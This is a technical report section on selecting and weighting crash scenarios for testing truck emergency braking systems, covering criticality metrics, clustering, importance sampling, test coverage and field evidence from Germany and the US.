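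Trucks present further obstacles. Chanove and colleagues included only crashes between two parties, at least one of them a car, which leaves out trucks that hit cyclists or pedestrians. CARE has no truck weights, so analysts could match German results for trucks above 12 or 16 tonnes only to national files, such as those of Sweden, Spain and Italy, one country at a time.

The alternative is to collect in-depth cases abroad. IGLAD, an international project that gathers such cases in a common format, has had 12 data suppliers in 11 countries since January 2026. VUFO contributes 100 cases a year, of which about three would be truck crashes if heavy trucks appear as often as in the GIDAS data that Schmidt and colleagues used.

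## Which cases count as critical?

Engineers cannot tell from case weights which cases are worth testing on a track. They call those cases critical, but they use the word in different ways. A critical crash may be frequent, harmful, hard to avoid, or hard for a particular system but manageable for another truck.

The last two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) separate dangerous traffic situations from triggering conditions. A truck close behind another vehicle on a motorway is in a dangerous situation whatever equipment it has. A triggering condition makes the system react wrongly, as when glare hides the vehicle ahead from a camera. Glare on an empty road harms nobody, and a truck with a short gap may still stop in time if its system works, so the worst scenarios combine the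 two.

### Speed, crashes and deaths

American data show how much crash frequency and harm can differ. For their braking proposal, NHTSA and FMCSA used 2017 to 2019 data on rear-end crashes, which averaged roughly 60,000 crashes and 388 deaths a year, and divided both totals by the speed of the striking vehicle. They give the shares for the slowest and fastest trucks, and the middle row below is the remainder.

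| Speed of the striking vehicle | Share of crashes | Share of deaths | Crashes a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 mph (48 km/h) | 53% | 1% | 31,800 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 30 to 55 mph | 30% | 10% | 18,000 | 39 | 2.2 |
| Over 55 mph (89 km/h) | 17% | 89% | 10,200 | 345 | 34 |

A crash in the fastest band was about 280 times as likely to kill someone as one in the slowest. That ratio is only a rough estimate because the agencies round to whole percentages. The 1% of deaths could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, or two to six deaths a year. Given the rounding in all four published percentages, the ratio could be anywhere from about 180 to 580.

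The boundary of the fastest band is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the proposal the agencies put 89% of the fatal crashes above 50 mph (80 km/h), not 55 mph. Either way, most of the deaths happen above 80 km/h, the highest speed at which NHTSA plans to test trucks braking without the driver's help. The limit is there because a system that failed at a higher speed could cause a dangerous collision on the track. If the test driver also brakes, the tests go up to 100 km/h.

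The same crashes rank in different orders under the four meanings of "critical". The table compares three rear-end situations. The first two columns use the speed bands above, and the third is based on the Bosch replays, in which the full system failed only against braking vehicles. The last column gives NHTSA's results for the 2021 Freightliner.

| Situation | Frequency | Harm per crash | Difficulty | Freightliner |
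|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing car, truck at 30 km/h | Highest | Lowest | Lowest | Hit the target |
| Standing car, truck at 85 km/h | Lowest | Highest | Middle | Avoided it |
| Car brakes hard, truck 12 m behind at 50 km/h | Middle | Middle | Highest | Not known |

An engineer who could run only one test would choose a different test under nearly every definition of "critical". Crash records can supply every column except Freightliner's, because that truck's fault became visible only when NHTSA tested it.

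### Weighting by harm

Harm weighting combines frequency and severity in one number. ASSESS, a European project on test methods for pre-crash safety systems in cars, was an early user of the method. McCarthy, Fagerlind and colleagues (2010), in *Preliminary Test Scenarios*, took the official cost of a death, a serious injury and a slight injury in ten EU countries. They set the cost of a death to 1 and averaged the other two across the countries by population. Each crash then received the value

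1 × people killed + 0.11 × people seriously injured + 0.011 × people slightly injured

so one death counts as much as about nine serious injuries or 91 slight ones. The weights changed the order of crash types in GIDAS cases from 2001 to 2007 that involved at least one car.

| Crash type | Share of crashes | Share after harm weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Turning or crossing at junctions | 38% | 27% |
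| Vehicles moving along the same road | 24% | 21% |
| Single vehicle | 17% | 28% |

One objection to weighting cases by harm is that a small number of deaths then determines the tests. The British in-depth cases in the same study include 93 people killed, 672 seriously injured and 2,708 slightly injured. Those killed make up 2.7% of the casualties but account for 47% of the total harm.

| Crash type (British cases) | Killed | Seriously injured | Slightly injured | Weighted harm |
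|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 35 | 186 | 499 | 60.9 |
| Same road, opposite directions | 27 | 130 | 268 | 44.2 |
| Turning or crossing at junctions | 15 | 178 | 842 | 43.8 |
| Same road, same direction | 2 | 50 | 850 | 16.9 |

Crashes between vehicles going the same way, such as rear-end crashes, injured more than twice as many people as crashes with oncoming traffic but carry less than half the weight. The two middle rows are so close that if one of the 27 people killed in crashes with oncoming traffic had survived with a serious injury, junction crashes would have ranked higher.

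The ranking of crash types depends on how injuries are weighted as well as on the number of deaths. Finland's official costs value a serious injury at 0.21 of a death and a slight one at 0.025, while Germany's use 0.07 and 0.003. Junction crashes cause about 20% more harm than crashes with oncoming traffic under the Finnish weights, but about 20% less under the German ones. McCarthy and colleagues attribute much of the difference between countries to how each calculates costs. Some ask people what they would pay to avoid an injury, which includes pain and grief, while others count only economic losses such as medical care and lost work. The researchers recommended testing how far the ranking depends on the weights.

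The objection matters less when there are many deaths. The American figures cover three years and more than 1,100 deaths in rear-end crashes by heavy vehicles, so no single crash can change the order of the speed bands. In an in-depth sample with a few dozen right-turn crashes, one crash could change the results much more easily. With such a small sample, it is safer to combine deaths with serious injuries, or to use the in-depth cases for speeds and geometry and take the severity from police files.

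### Time to collision, required deceleration and post-encroachment time

To judge whether anyone could have prevented a crash, which its frequency and harm don't show, engineers use criticality metrics, formulas that measure how close a traffic situation is to a collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews several dozen of them, three of which are especially common.

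Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if both carry on as they are. For a truck behind a slower vehicle in the same lane, it is

TTC = d / (v_T − v_L)

where d is the gap, v_T the truck's speed and v_L the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the truck is not closing in, the TTC is infinite.

Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent the collision:

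a_req = a_L + (v_T − v_L)² / 2d

Here a_L is the deceleration of the vehicle ahead, or zero if its speed is constant. The formula holds as long as that vehicle is still moving when the truck has slowed to the same speed. Otherwise the calculation has to use a comparison of the two vehicles' stopping distances.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the gap between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other entering it:

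PET = t_entry(second) − t_exit(first)

If a cyclist clears the crossing area 3.0 seconds into a recording and the turning truck enters it at 4.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. Analysts can calculate PET only after the event, so it suits the study of near misses in recorded traffic. It also ignores how severe a collision would have been, so a gap of 1.2 seconds in front of a truck counts the same as one in front of another bicycle.

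TTC works well for following traffic but poorly for turning trucks. Westhofen and colleagues point out that a calculation that assumes constant speed and direction often predicts no collision at a junction. In BASt's first test, the TTC is infinite until the truck begins to turn, by which time the driver should already know about the cyclist.

Thresholds cause a further problem because many people know them from cars. Suppose a car and a truck are each travelling at 80 km/h towards a standing vehicle 44.4 m away, so both have a TTC of 2 seconds, and an analyst counts a situation as critical only when the TTC falls below 1.5 seconds. The braking values below are assumptions, except for the truck's delay, which comes from the Bosch simulations.

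| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum deceleration | 9 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Delay before the brakes take effect | 0.2 s | 0.55 s |
| Distance left for braking | 40.0 m | 32.2 m |
| Required deceleration | 6.2 m/s² | 7.7 m/s² |
| Required divided by maximum | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The last row gives the brake threat number. At 1 or more, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. The car needs about 70% of its braking capacity to stop in time, while the truck brakes as hard as it can and still hits the standing vehicle at about 37 km/h. Under the 1.5-second threshold, both situations would have counted as harmless.

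A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because the time a truck needs depends on its speed. With the same brakes, it has to start braking when impact is 1.0 second away at 20 km/h, 1.5 seconds away at 41 km/h and 2.4 seconds away at 80 km/h. A fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds therefore flags slow approaches that the truck could easily handle and misses faster, deadlier ones that it could not. The brake threat number avoids this, but calculating it requires knowing how hard the truck could have braked, and police files contain little or nothing about that.

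Analysts can also exclude hard cases before they calculate any metric. When NHTSA and FMCSA counted the crashes that automatic braking could prevent, they left out those in which the truck had just changed lanes, the road was icy or the struck vehicle was a motorcycle, because they were unsure how well a system would perform. An earlier NHTSA study, *A Target Population for Automatic Emergency Braking in Heavy Vehicles* (Glassbrenner, Morgan and colleagues, 2017), went further. It filtered police-reported crashes by road and weather conditions, visual obstructions, speed and the movements of both vehicles, and subtracted crashes that other new safety rules should prevent. This left 11,499 crashes a year, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4,186 from sampling alone. Looser filters would have left as many as 40,593.

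This caution makes sense for estimating benefits, since it keeps a regulator from overstating them. But test scenarios drawn from such a list lean towards crashes that systems can already handle.

### Choosing representatives by clustering

Even after ranking, an analyst may have hundreds of cases but be able to run only a few tests. Clustering sorts similar cases into groups so that one case can represent each group. A common method is k-medoids, where k is the number of groups and a medoid is the case with the smallest total distance to the others in its group.

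This example uses six invented rear-end crashes, each described by the truck's speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead. The distance between two crashes is the difference in truck speed plus the difference in the speed of the vehicle ahead.

| Case | Truck (km/h) | Vehicle ahead (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 |
| C | 35 | 10 |
| D | 65 | 10 |
| E | 80 | 0 |
| F | 90 | 0 |

With two groups, the method runs as follows.

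1. Pick two cases as provisional medoids, here A and B.
2. Assign every other case to the nearer medoid. C, D, E and F are all nearer to B, so the groups are A alone and B to F.
3. In each group, find the case with the smallest total distance to the rest. In the large group this is D, with a total of 135. E comes close, with 140.
4. Assign the cases again, now to A or D. B and C move to A's group, while E and F stay with D.
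5. Find the medoids again. They are now B and E.
6. Assign once more. No case changes group, so the method stops.

The two tests would be a truck at 30 km/h and a truck at 80 km/h, each approaching a standing vehicle. The average truck speed in the six cases is 54 km/h, but none of the trucks was travelling at that speed. A medoid is always a real case, so its speeds, gap and road layout fit together. If the cases have weights, the analyst multiplies the distance from a candidate medoid to each case by that case's weight, and the chosen medoid then represents the total weight of its group.

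In two of the six crashes the vehicle ahead was moving, but neither test includes a moving vehicle ahead. Using more groups would help, as would a distance measure that gives more weight to that vehicle's speed, but both are choices that affect the resulting tests.

Similarity can be measured by how scenarios unfold as well as by their parameters. In *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) simulated about 400 versions of a right turn in which a truck and a second car hid a pedestrian from the turning car. They compared the runs by how the turning car moved or by how the danger developed over time. The second car's speed had almost no effect, so varying it would have produced many near-identical tests.

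In one study that grouped cases with the DBSCAN algorithm, the clusters met where the danger was greatest. A medoid lies near the middle of its cluster, so here it would be well away from the border, where a small change makes the difference between a near miss and a collision. The researchers suggest also looking for archetypes, the extreme cases at the outer edge of a cluster. DBSCAN groups cases that lie close together and does not need the number of clusters in advance. It also sets isolated cases aside as noise, and in crash data an isolated case may be a rare but deadly one.

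### Testing the hard cases more often

Simulation allows many more tests than a track, but an analyst can still waste runs on situations the system handles without failing. Suppose that in 2% of the rear-end situations in a weighted file, the vehicle ahead brakes hard in front of a truck that is following too closely. The simulated system fails to prevent a collision in a quarter of these situations and in none of the others, so its true failure rate is 0.5%. If the analyst draws 1,000 situations at random, only about 20 will be of this kind, and about five will end in a collision. The estimated failure rate would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, nearly half the true rate.

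Importance sampling draws the hard situations more often and corrects for this afterwards. Each run receives the weight

weight = share in the real population / share in the test runs

If half of the 1,000 runs are hard, each hard run has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and each easy run a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. About 125 of the 500 hard runs end in a collision. The weighted estimate is 125 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.5%, which matches the true rate, and the typical error falls to about 0.04 percentage points. Random drawing would need nearly 30 times as many runs to be as precise. Without the weights, the analyst would report a failure rate of 12.5%.

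The method depends on knowing which cases are hard. If the system also failed in one of the 500 easy runs, that failure would count as much as 49 failures in hard runs and raise the estimate from 0.5% to 0.7%. A fault like the Freightliner's would show up this way, because the test's designers would have classed a slow approach to a standing car as easy. The method also depends on the estimate that 2% of situations are hard. If the real share were 4%, the failure rate would be twice as high, and extra runs would not reveal the error.

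### Typical cases or worst cases

The choice is harder on a test track, where a few dozen runs at most are possible. People who favour typical cases argue that manufacturers design for the tests, so the tests should resemble the crashes that happen most often or do the most harm. Results from typical cases can also be used to estimate how many crashes a system would avoid. An extreme test may be impossible to pass, so it would not separate good systems from bad ones. Or it may push manufacturers towards very early braking, which annoys drivers and can cause a crash behind the truck.

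Testing the worst cases can reduce the number of tests needed, because a system that handles the hardest situation should also handle easier ones. BASt chose its eight turning tests on similar reasoning. Tests based on typical cases can also be too easy, since a truck could pass all of them with no margin left for a wet road or a heavier load.

This argument assumes that performance falls steadily as the situation gets harder, but the Freightliner failed only at low speeds. The test programme therefore has to include easy tests as well as hard ones.

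The American proposal, from NHTSA and FMCSA, would let testers choose any speed between 10 and 80 km/h for the approach to a stopped vehicle, so a manufacturer could not prepare for a few listed speeds. It also limits how hard the worst case can be, so that no truck needs better brakes than the existing stopping-distance rules require. In the test with a braking vehicle at 50 km/h, the gap is at least 21 m and the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). If the car ahead reaches its full deceleration at once, a truck that can brake at 8 m/s² has about 2.4 seconds before it must brake fully, roughly twice as long as in Euro NCAP's hardest test at that speed.

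### Points as weights

A rating adds up results from different tests, so the points it gives each test act as weights, however they were chosen. Euro NCAP's truck rating divides its 100 points for crash avoidance into 35 for rear-end crashes, 25 for pedestrians and cyclists in front of the truck, 15 for cyclists beside a turning truck and 25 for lane departure.

The same protocol gives crash shares for each category, so its points can be compared with deaths. Rear-end crashes account for 9% of car and van occupant deaths in HGV crashes and 17% of truck occupant deaths. If car occupants are about half of all those killed and truck occupants a tenth, as van Schagen and Goldenbeld report, rear-end crashes account for about 6 of every 100 deaths. Pedestrians make up 16% of deaths in HGV crashes and cyclists 10%. From British data, the frontal tests appear to cover 40 to 45% of pedestrian deaths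 and 17% of cyclist deaths, and the turning tests 22% of cyclist deaths.

| Category | Points | Deaths covered, per 100 in HGV crashes | Points per death covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 35 | about 6 | 6 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists in front | 25 | about 8.5 | 3 |
| Cyclists beside a turning truck | 15 | about 2 | 7 |

These figures are rough because they mix European totals with British crash types, but the gap between 3 and 6 is large. Relative to deaths, people in front of the truck get about half the points that rear-end crashes get. Lane departure is missing because the protocol counts all head-on and single-vehicle crashes with trucks, including those in which the other driver strayed.

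Rear-end crashes account for 20% of injured car and van occupants and 49% of injured truck occupants. Combined with the shares in CARE, that is about 21 of every 100 people injured in HGV crashes, compared with 16 for all vulnerable road users. The 35 points for rear-end crashes therefore fit a ranking by injuries better than one by deaths. Euro NCAP may have given the turning tests their points for a different reason, since it wants to reward trucks that brake for the cyclist, which regulation does not require.

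Weights also apply within each category. In the rear-end tests with a stationary car, runs at 50 km/h and above earn twice as many points as slower runs. The table compares this weighting with the American speed bands.

| Truck speed | US crashes | US deaths | Points for a standing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 mph (tests at 10 to 40 km/h) | 53% | 1% | 29% |
| 30 to 55 mph (tests at 50 to 80 km/h) | 30% | 10% | 57% |
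| Over 55 mph (test at 90 km/h) | 17% | 89% | 14% |

European trucks rarely exceed 90 km/h, so the bands do not transfer exactly, but the points are clearly not distributed in proportion to either crashes or deaths. A truck that stops for a standing car from every speed of 40 km/h or more, but earns nothing below that, would get 79% of the points. It would score at least 99% if the speeds were weighted by American deaths, and could score as little as 47% if they were weighted by crashes.

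The same choice appears in the pedestrian tests. In one, a child runs out from behind an obstruction. This is probably the hardest pedestrian test, since the sensor detects the child late. Its points count half as much as those for an adult crossing in plain view, and it makes up about 10% of the pedestrian score.

The turning tests award up to 24 points but cap the total at 15. Half of the runs are done with the indicator on and half with it off. A truck that brakes for the cyclist only when the driver has indicated could therefore earn 12 points, enough for the category's top grade, "Good", although drivers in real crashes may not have indicated. The scoring does reflect how these crashes injure people, because a truck that touches the cyclist but stops before running over them keeps three-quarters of the points for that run, whatever its speed at impact.

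## How much of the real crash population does a set of tests cover?

Coverage is the weighted share of real crashes that a set of tests represents. It is the product of two shares, conflict coverage and parameter coverage. Conflict coverage is the share of all crashes whose conflict appears in at least one test. Parameter coverage is the share of those crashes whose speeds, distances and road conditions lie within the range of the tests. For example, a rear-end crash at night counts towards conflict coverage if there is any rear-end test, but towards parameter coverage only if a rear-end test takes place in the dark.

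### Three conflicts, a fifth of the crashes

The AEROFLEX project chose its three scenarios partly for frequency and partly to protect pedestrians and cyclists. Together they contain 106 + 43 + 34 = 183 cases. Schindler and colleagues had 926 two-party truck cases in GIDAS, so conflict coverage is 183 / 926 ≈ 19.8%. This percentage depends on which crashes are counted in the denominator.

| Population | Cases | Share in the three scenarios |
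|---|---|---|
| All trucks of 16 tonnes or more in GIDAS | 1,091 | 16.8% |
| Two-party cases with a known conflict | 926 | 19.8% |
| The same, without trucks struck from behind | 813 | 22.5% |

The last row is the fairest for judging systems on the truck, because it leaves out crashes that braking the truck cannot prevent. Adding the 133 crossing and entering conflicts to the tests would raise coverage of the 926 cases to 34%, and also adding the 41 truck lane changes would raise it to 39%. But the crossing group contains several different conflicts, so a single extra test would cover only part of it.

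All these figures count each case equally. Weighting the cases would change them, and so would choosing a different road network. *Einfluss von Notbremssystemen auf die Entwicklung von Lkw-Auffahrunfällen auf Bundesautobahnen* (Straßgütl and Sander, 2021), a BASt report on emergency braking and truck rear-end crashes, covers German motorway crashes for which a truck or coach was mainly responsible. In 2018, 31.0% of these were rear-end crashes and 38.6% were lane departures. Straßgütl and Sander also cite an in-depth study of 145 severe crashes in Brandenburg involving trucks above 12 tonnes, of which 25 (17%) were rear-end crashes caused by the truck. The same rear-end test can therefore cover about a third of the motorway crashes but only about a sixth of the Brandenburg ones.

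### Four parameters at 90% each

Suppose the rear-end tests span 90% of real cases on each of four parameters: truck speed, speed of the vehicle ahead, gap and road grip. If the four are independent, the tests span

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

of the cases on all four at once. If the other two AEROFLEX scenarios did equally well, total coverage would be 19.8% × 66% ≈ 13%.

Coverage falls quickly as parameters are added. If the tests span 90% of cases on each parameter and the parameters are independent, they cover 43% of cases with eight parameters and 28% with twelve. To cover 90% of cases with four independent parameters, the tests would have to span 97.4% of cases on each.

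Real parameters are rarely independent. Take 100 crashes, of which ten lie outside the tested speeds and ten outside the tested gaps. If the same ten crashes are unusual in both respects, the tests still span 90. If they are twenty different crashes, the tests span only 80. Independence gives 81, because on average one crash is unusual in both. In general, if the tests span a share p of the cases on each of n parameters, joint coverage lies between

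1 − n(1 − p) and p

or between 60% and 90% for the four parameters above. The independent result of 66% is close to the bottom of that range, so dependence is more likely to help than to hurt.

In CARE, 78% of HGV crashes happened in daylight and 72% on a dry road, and Euro NCAP runs its truck rear-end tests only in those conditions. The share of crashes with both must lie between 50% and 72%, and would be 56% if light and road surface were unrelated. Because darkness and wet roads are both more common in winter, the true share is probably a little above 56%. This share measures how many crashes happened in the test conditions, not how trucks perform in other conditions. A radar that works in daylight usually works at night too, but a wet road lengthens every truck's braking distance.

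Counting every crash that falls within the tested ranges also overstates coverage, because testers drive only single points within them. With both vehicles at 80 km/h and the one ahead about to brake, Euro NCAP tests gaps of 30 m and 50 m. Whether these tests represent a crash at 70 km/h with a gap of 20 m depends on how much difference the analyst tolerates. With a tolerance of 5 km/h and 5 m they do not, and with 10 km/h and 10 m they do, so a coverage figure means little without its tolerance. Even with a stated tolerance, the figure assumes that a truck that passes one test would also handle slightly different situations, which was not true of the Freightliner.

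### Other ways to measure coverage

Software testers use combinatorial coverage, which counts combinations of values instead of crashes. Four parameters with three values each give 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests are only 11% of these but can include all 54 possible pairs of values. Covering every pair is useful if most failures depend on one or two parameters. Combinatorial coverage, like BASt's eight turning tests, does not account for how often each combination occurs.

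Another approach compares whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative curves, for example between the speeds in a test set and those in a crash database. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the two sets of values do not overlap. It compares one parameter at a time, so it misses differences in how two datasets combine parameters.

### Crashes made from ordinary driving

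A crash database may be too small to fill the parameter ranges, or a country may not have one. One remedy is to take recordings of normal traffic and turn them into crashes. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tested how well the result resembles real crashes. Olleja and Bärgman worked at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and Lübbe at Autoliv, a maker of vehicle safety equipment. They used three sources:

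- **GIDAS.** 134 motorway rear-end crashes from the pre-crash matrix.
- **SHRP2.** An American study that followed 3,247 drivers over almost 80 million km. The researchers started from 211 near-crashes on all kinds of road and could use 131.
- **highD.** Drone videos of six stretches of German motorway, with 110,000 vehicles, each in view for about 420 m. The researchers kept interactions in which the vehicle ahead braked at 2 m/s² or more and the follower was no more than five seconds behind. These yielded 378 crashes.

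To create crashes, they let the vehicle ahead brake as recorded and kept the follower at a constant speed from the moment the leader's deceleration reached 1 m/s², as if its driver were asleep. They then replayed all three sets with two emergency braking systems. The basic system brakes at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash. The comfort-based system also waits until the driver could no longer steer comfortably around the vehicle ahead, which reduces unnecessary braking but delays necessary braking.

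| | GIDAS | SHRP2 | highD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes replayed | 134 | 131 | 378 |
| Speed difference at the start of 10 km/h or less | 13% | 75% | 89% |
| Crashes left with the basic system | 22 (16%) | 12 (9%) | 11 (3%) |
| Crashes left with the comfort-based system | 34 (25%) | 19.9 (15%) | 41 (11%) |

The fractional figure for SHRP2 arises because the researchers had no data on the vehicles' lateral positions and averaged over positions from highD.

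The second row shows the main difference. In most of the generated crashes, one vehicle follows another at about the same speed until the leader brakes. In most of the GIDAS crashes, the follower catches up with a much slower or standing vehicle, or a vehicle cuts in at a much lower speed. Tests limited to starting speed differences of at most 10 km/h would cover 89% of the highD crashes but only 13% of the GIDAS crashes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions of starting speed difference is therefore at least 0.76.

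Impact speeds were also much higher in GIDAS, partly because it includes only crashes with a suspected injury. The time between the leader's first braking and the impact was similar in GIDAS and SHRP2 but clearly different in highD. Olleja and colleagues conclude that a few tens of hours of everyday driving are of little use for assessing emergency braking, while near-crashes can supplement real crashes when comparing two systems. The table supports this, since the basic system does better in all three sources, by 6 to 9 percentage points. But an engineer who relied on SHRP2 would expect the basic system to fail in 9% of crashes, while it fails in 16% of those in GIDAS.

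The near-crashes also provided data on false alarms, which crash databases cannot supply. The researchers ran both systems on the original recordings, in which no one had crashed. The basic system braked in 28 of the 131 near-crashes and the comfort-based one in about 25. Olleja and colleagues count all of these as false alarms, although they acknowledge that some of the situations were critical. In the highD recordings, each system braked only four times, always in slow traffic jams.

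Neither simulated system resembles a truck's. Both brake at up to 10 m/s² after a delay of 0.08 seconds, and the comfort-based one assumes that a driver will accept 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, at which a truck with a high load could tip over. The study is therefore more useful for judging the choice of data than for estimating how many truck crashes either system would prevent.

### Synthetic crash populations

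Newer work combines several data sources. Investigators reconstructing a crash can estimate the impact speed fairly well, but without a recording they can rarely recover how speeds changed before it. To address this, *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) pools rear-end crashes from two datasets, adds selected SHRP2 near-crashes as variations on them, and models how the vehicle ahead slowed down. The selection matters because Olleja and colleagues found that near-crashes contain few of the fast catch-up situations common in injury crashes.

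*Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) adds a model of the following vehicle. Each synthetic crash is a list of twelve numbers that describe the starting situation and the behaviour of both vehicles. The method has three steps:

1. Describe real rear-end crashes by these parameters.
2. Build reference datasets from them.
3. Simulate many combinations, keep the valid ones, and weight them by iterative proportional fitting (raking) until they match the reference data.

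The synthetic population is meant to range from light bumper contact to the most severe crashes, which would fill the gap that GIDAS leaves by excluding crashes without injury. It also avoids the loss of coverage that comes from setting a range for each parameter separately. If tests spanned 90% of cases on each of twelve independent parameters, they would jointly span 28%. A synthetic population contains whole crashes, each weighted by how common its combination of parameter values is.

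To validate the result, the paper compares synthetic and reference crashes, including the distribution of speed changes that the impact causes in the vehicle ahead. Raking makes the two sets agree on the variables it uses, so agreement on other variables, or with crashes not used in the modelling, is much stronger evidence that the synthetic crashes are realistic. For trucks, the models would also need new data, because SHRP2 recorded volunteers in cars and other light vehicles, which brake harder than a laden truck and whose drivers sit lower.

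### Did truck rear-end crashes fall?

Field results offer an outside check on the tests, because crashes should become rarer if the tests represent real crashes and trucks pass them. The early signs from Germany were poor. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 2017 talk by Erwin Petersen, of Lower Saxony's road safety association, as showing that emergency braking had only a minor effect on German motorways. Straßgütl and Sander found that rear-end crashes caused by trucks and coaches rose by 21% between 2009 and 2018, while lane departures fell by 7% and other crashes hardly changed.

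Petersen analysed Lower Saxony's motorways in detail for 2015, when the EU made emergency braking compulsory on new trucks. Landesverkehrswacht's *Notbrems-Assistenzsysteme für Nutzkraftwagen* reports 146 crashes with trucks above 7.5 tonnes that killed or seriously injured someone. Emergency braking was relevant to 59 of them (40%). A system that only just met the second step of the EU rule would have avoided 14 of the 59 (24%), and the best systems on the market would have avoided about 51 (86%). The 86% is close to the 84% that Bosch obtained by simulation.

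The weak minimum rule is one explanation for the disappointing trend. It cannot be the only one, because Petersen estimates that about half of the systems on the market already slowed the truck by more than 40 km/h, or stopped it, before it reached a standing vehicle.

Slow fleet renewal probably mattered more. The rule applied only to new trucks and did not require owners to retrofit old ones. Between 2012 and 2018, the number of German tractor units under two years old grew by 12%, while the number aged ten years or more almost doubled. Rear-end crashes caused by trucks and coaches of that age more than doubled over the same period.

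Drivers can also switch the system off. Petersen reports that older drivers in particular do this to escape its warnings, and that every manufacturer provides a switch, although the rule allows one but does not require it. A driver startled by the warning while looking at a phone may also stamp on the accelerator instead of the brake, which some systems treat as a deliberate override and cancel the braking. Police files contain no reliable count of either case.

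The yearly crash counts were too small to show a modest benefit from emergency braking in any case. In 2015, Lower Saxony had 46 severe crashes in which a truck above 7.5 tonnes ran into the end of a jam or into slow traffic. Trucks under two years old cover about 31% of German truck mileage. If emergency braking prevented half of their crashes of this kind, the total would fall by about seven. Two such yearly counts can differ by up to about 18 by chance alone.

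### Comparing new trucks with old ones

To separate the effect of the braking systems from these trends, Straßgütl and Sander compared four groups of motorway crashes mainly caused by German-registered trucks and coaches above 8 tonnes. The groups covered new and older vehicles, before the rule (2010 to 2012) and after it (2016 to 2018). New vehicles were at most about two years old, and older ones had been registered six to eight years before the crash.

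| Crashes | 2010–2012 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, new vehicles | 311 | 268 | −13.8% |
| Rear-end, older vehicles | 191 | 216 | +13.1% |
| Other, new vehicles | 191 | 215 | +12.6% |
| Other, older vehicles | 129 | 120 | −7.0% |

"Other" crashes exclude lane departures, because lane departure warning became compulsory at the same time. The calculation has three steps:

1. For rear-end crashes, the change in new vehicles relative to older ones is (268/311) / (216/191) ≈ 0.76.
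2. For other crashes, which emergency braking should not affect, it is (215/191) / (120/129) ≈ 1.21.
3. Dividing one by the other gives 0.76 / 1.21 ≈ 0.63, a reduction of 37%.

The report calls this effect significant, but the estimate is imprecise. If the eight counts vary only by chance, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 58%.

The estimated effect of emergency braking also depends on the comparison used. Without the second step, which corrects for other crashes, it would be 24%. One could instead correct for the number of vehicles on the road. Between the two periods, the number of tractor units up to two years old rose by 28%, and the number between five and ten years old rose by 51%. If rear-end crashes had followed these numbers, the ratio in the first step would have been 0.85, and the effect of emergency braking would be only about 10%. This check is rough because the registration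 figures cover only tractor units and a wider age band, but it lowers the estimate, whereas the correction for other crashes raises it.

Some trucks in the earlier period already had emergency braking, which makes the estimate too low. Many of the new trucks performed better than the first step of the rule required, so Straßgütl and Sander think 37% somewhat overstates the effect of that step. Systems that drivers had switched off or overridden count as fitted, so the figure reflects how drivers actually use emergency braking.

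The remaining crashes may also have become less severe. Rear-end crashes with a serious injury fell by 28% among new vehicles and rose by 63% among older ones. Fatal rear-end crashes more than halved among new vehicles, but there were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

A reduction of this size is compatible with the 21% rise in all truck rear-end crashes. If new trucks cover 31% of the mileage and have 37% fewer rear-end crashes, the total falls by about 11%, and an ageing and growing fleet can easily outweigh that.

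### The American fleets

Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared crashes per mile travelled in trucks with and without forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking. The data came from 62 carriers, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Study Shows Automatic Emergency Braking Reduces Heavy Duty Truck Accidents* (2020). RoadSafe's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* reports 44% fewer rear-end crashes with forward collision warning and 41% fewer with automatic emergency braking.

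These figures are similar to the German one, but they come from a weaker comparison. US DOT's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that trucks with a collision warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds. Crashes in which a heavy vehicle runs into the one ahead make up only about 11% of heavy-vehicle crashes in the United States, so preventing 44% of them would lower the total by about 5%. To explain the whole 22%, they would have to be half of all crashes in these fleets. The trucks with warnings may have been newer, had better drivers or worked on safer roads, and any such advantage would inflate the rear-end result too. The German study guards against this by using the new trucks' other crashes as a control.

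The American result is also surprising because the systems that brake did no better than those that only warn. In the Bosch simulations, the full system prevented more than three times as many crashes as the warning alone. The difference may be partly due to early American truck systems that did not brake for a stopped vehicle, and partly due to the Bosch driver model, which assumes that nobody brakes before the warning.

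### What trucks record when they brake

Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025), in *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, studied emergency braking on real roads. They used logs of tens of thousands of events from 2019 to 2021, recorded by Volvo and Renault trucks registered in France and Germany. Each log covers the three seconds before and the three seconds after the truck began to brake automatically. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Volvo.

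In 77% of the events, the driver was already braking when the collision warning sounded. Full emergency braking, at more than 5 m/s², occurred in only 4.8% of events, and in nearly all of those the driver was braking too. Most interventions therefore supported a driver who had already reacted. Similarly, two-thirds of truck drivers in the Bosch cases had braked, but not fully.

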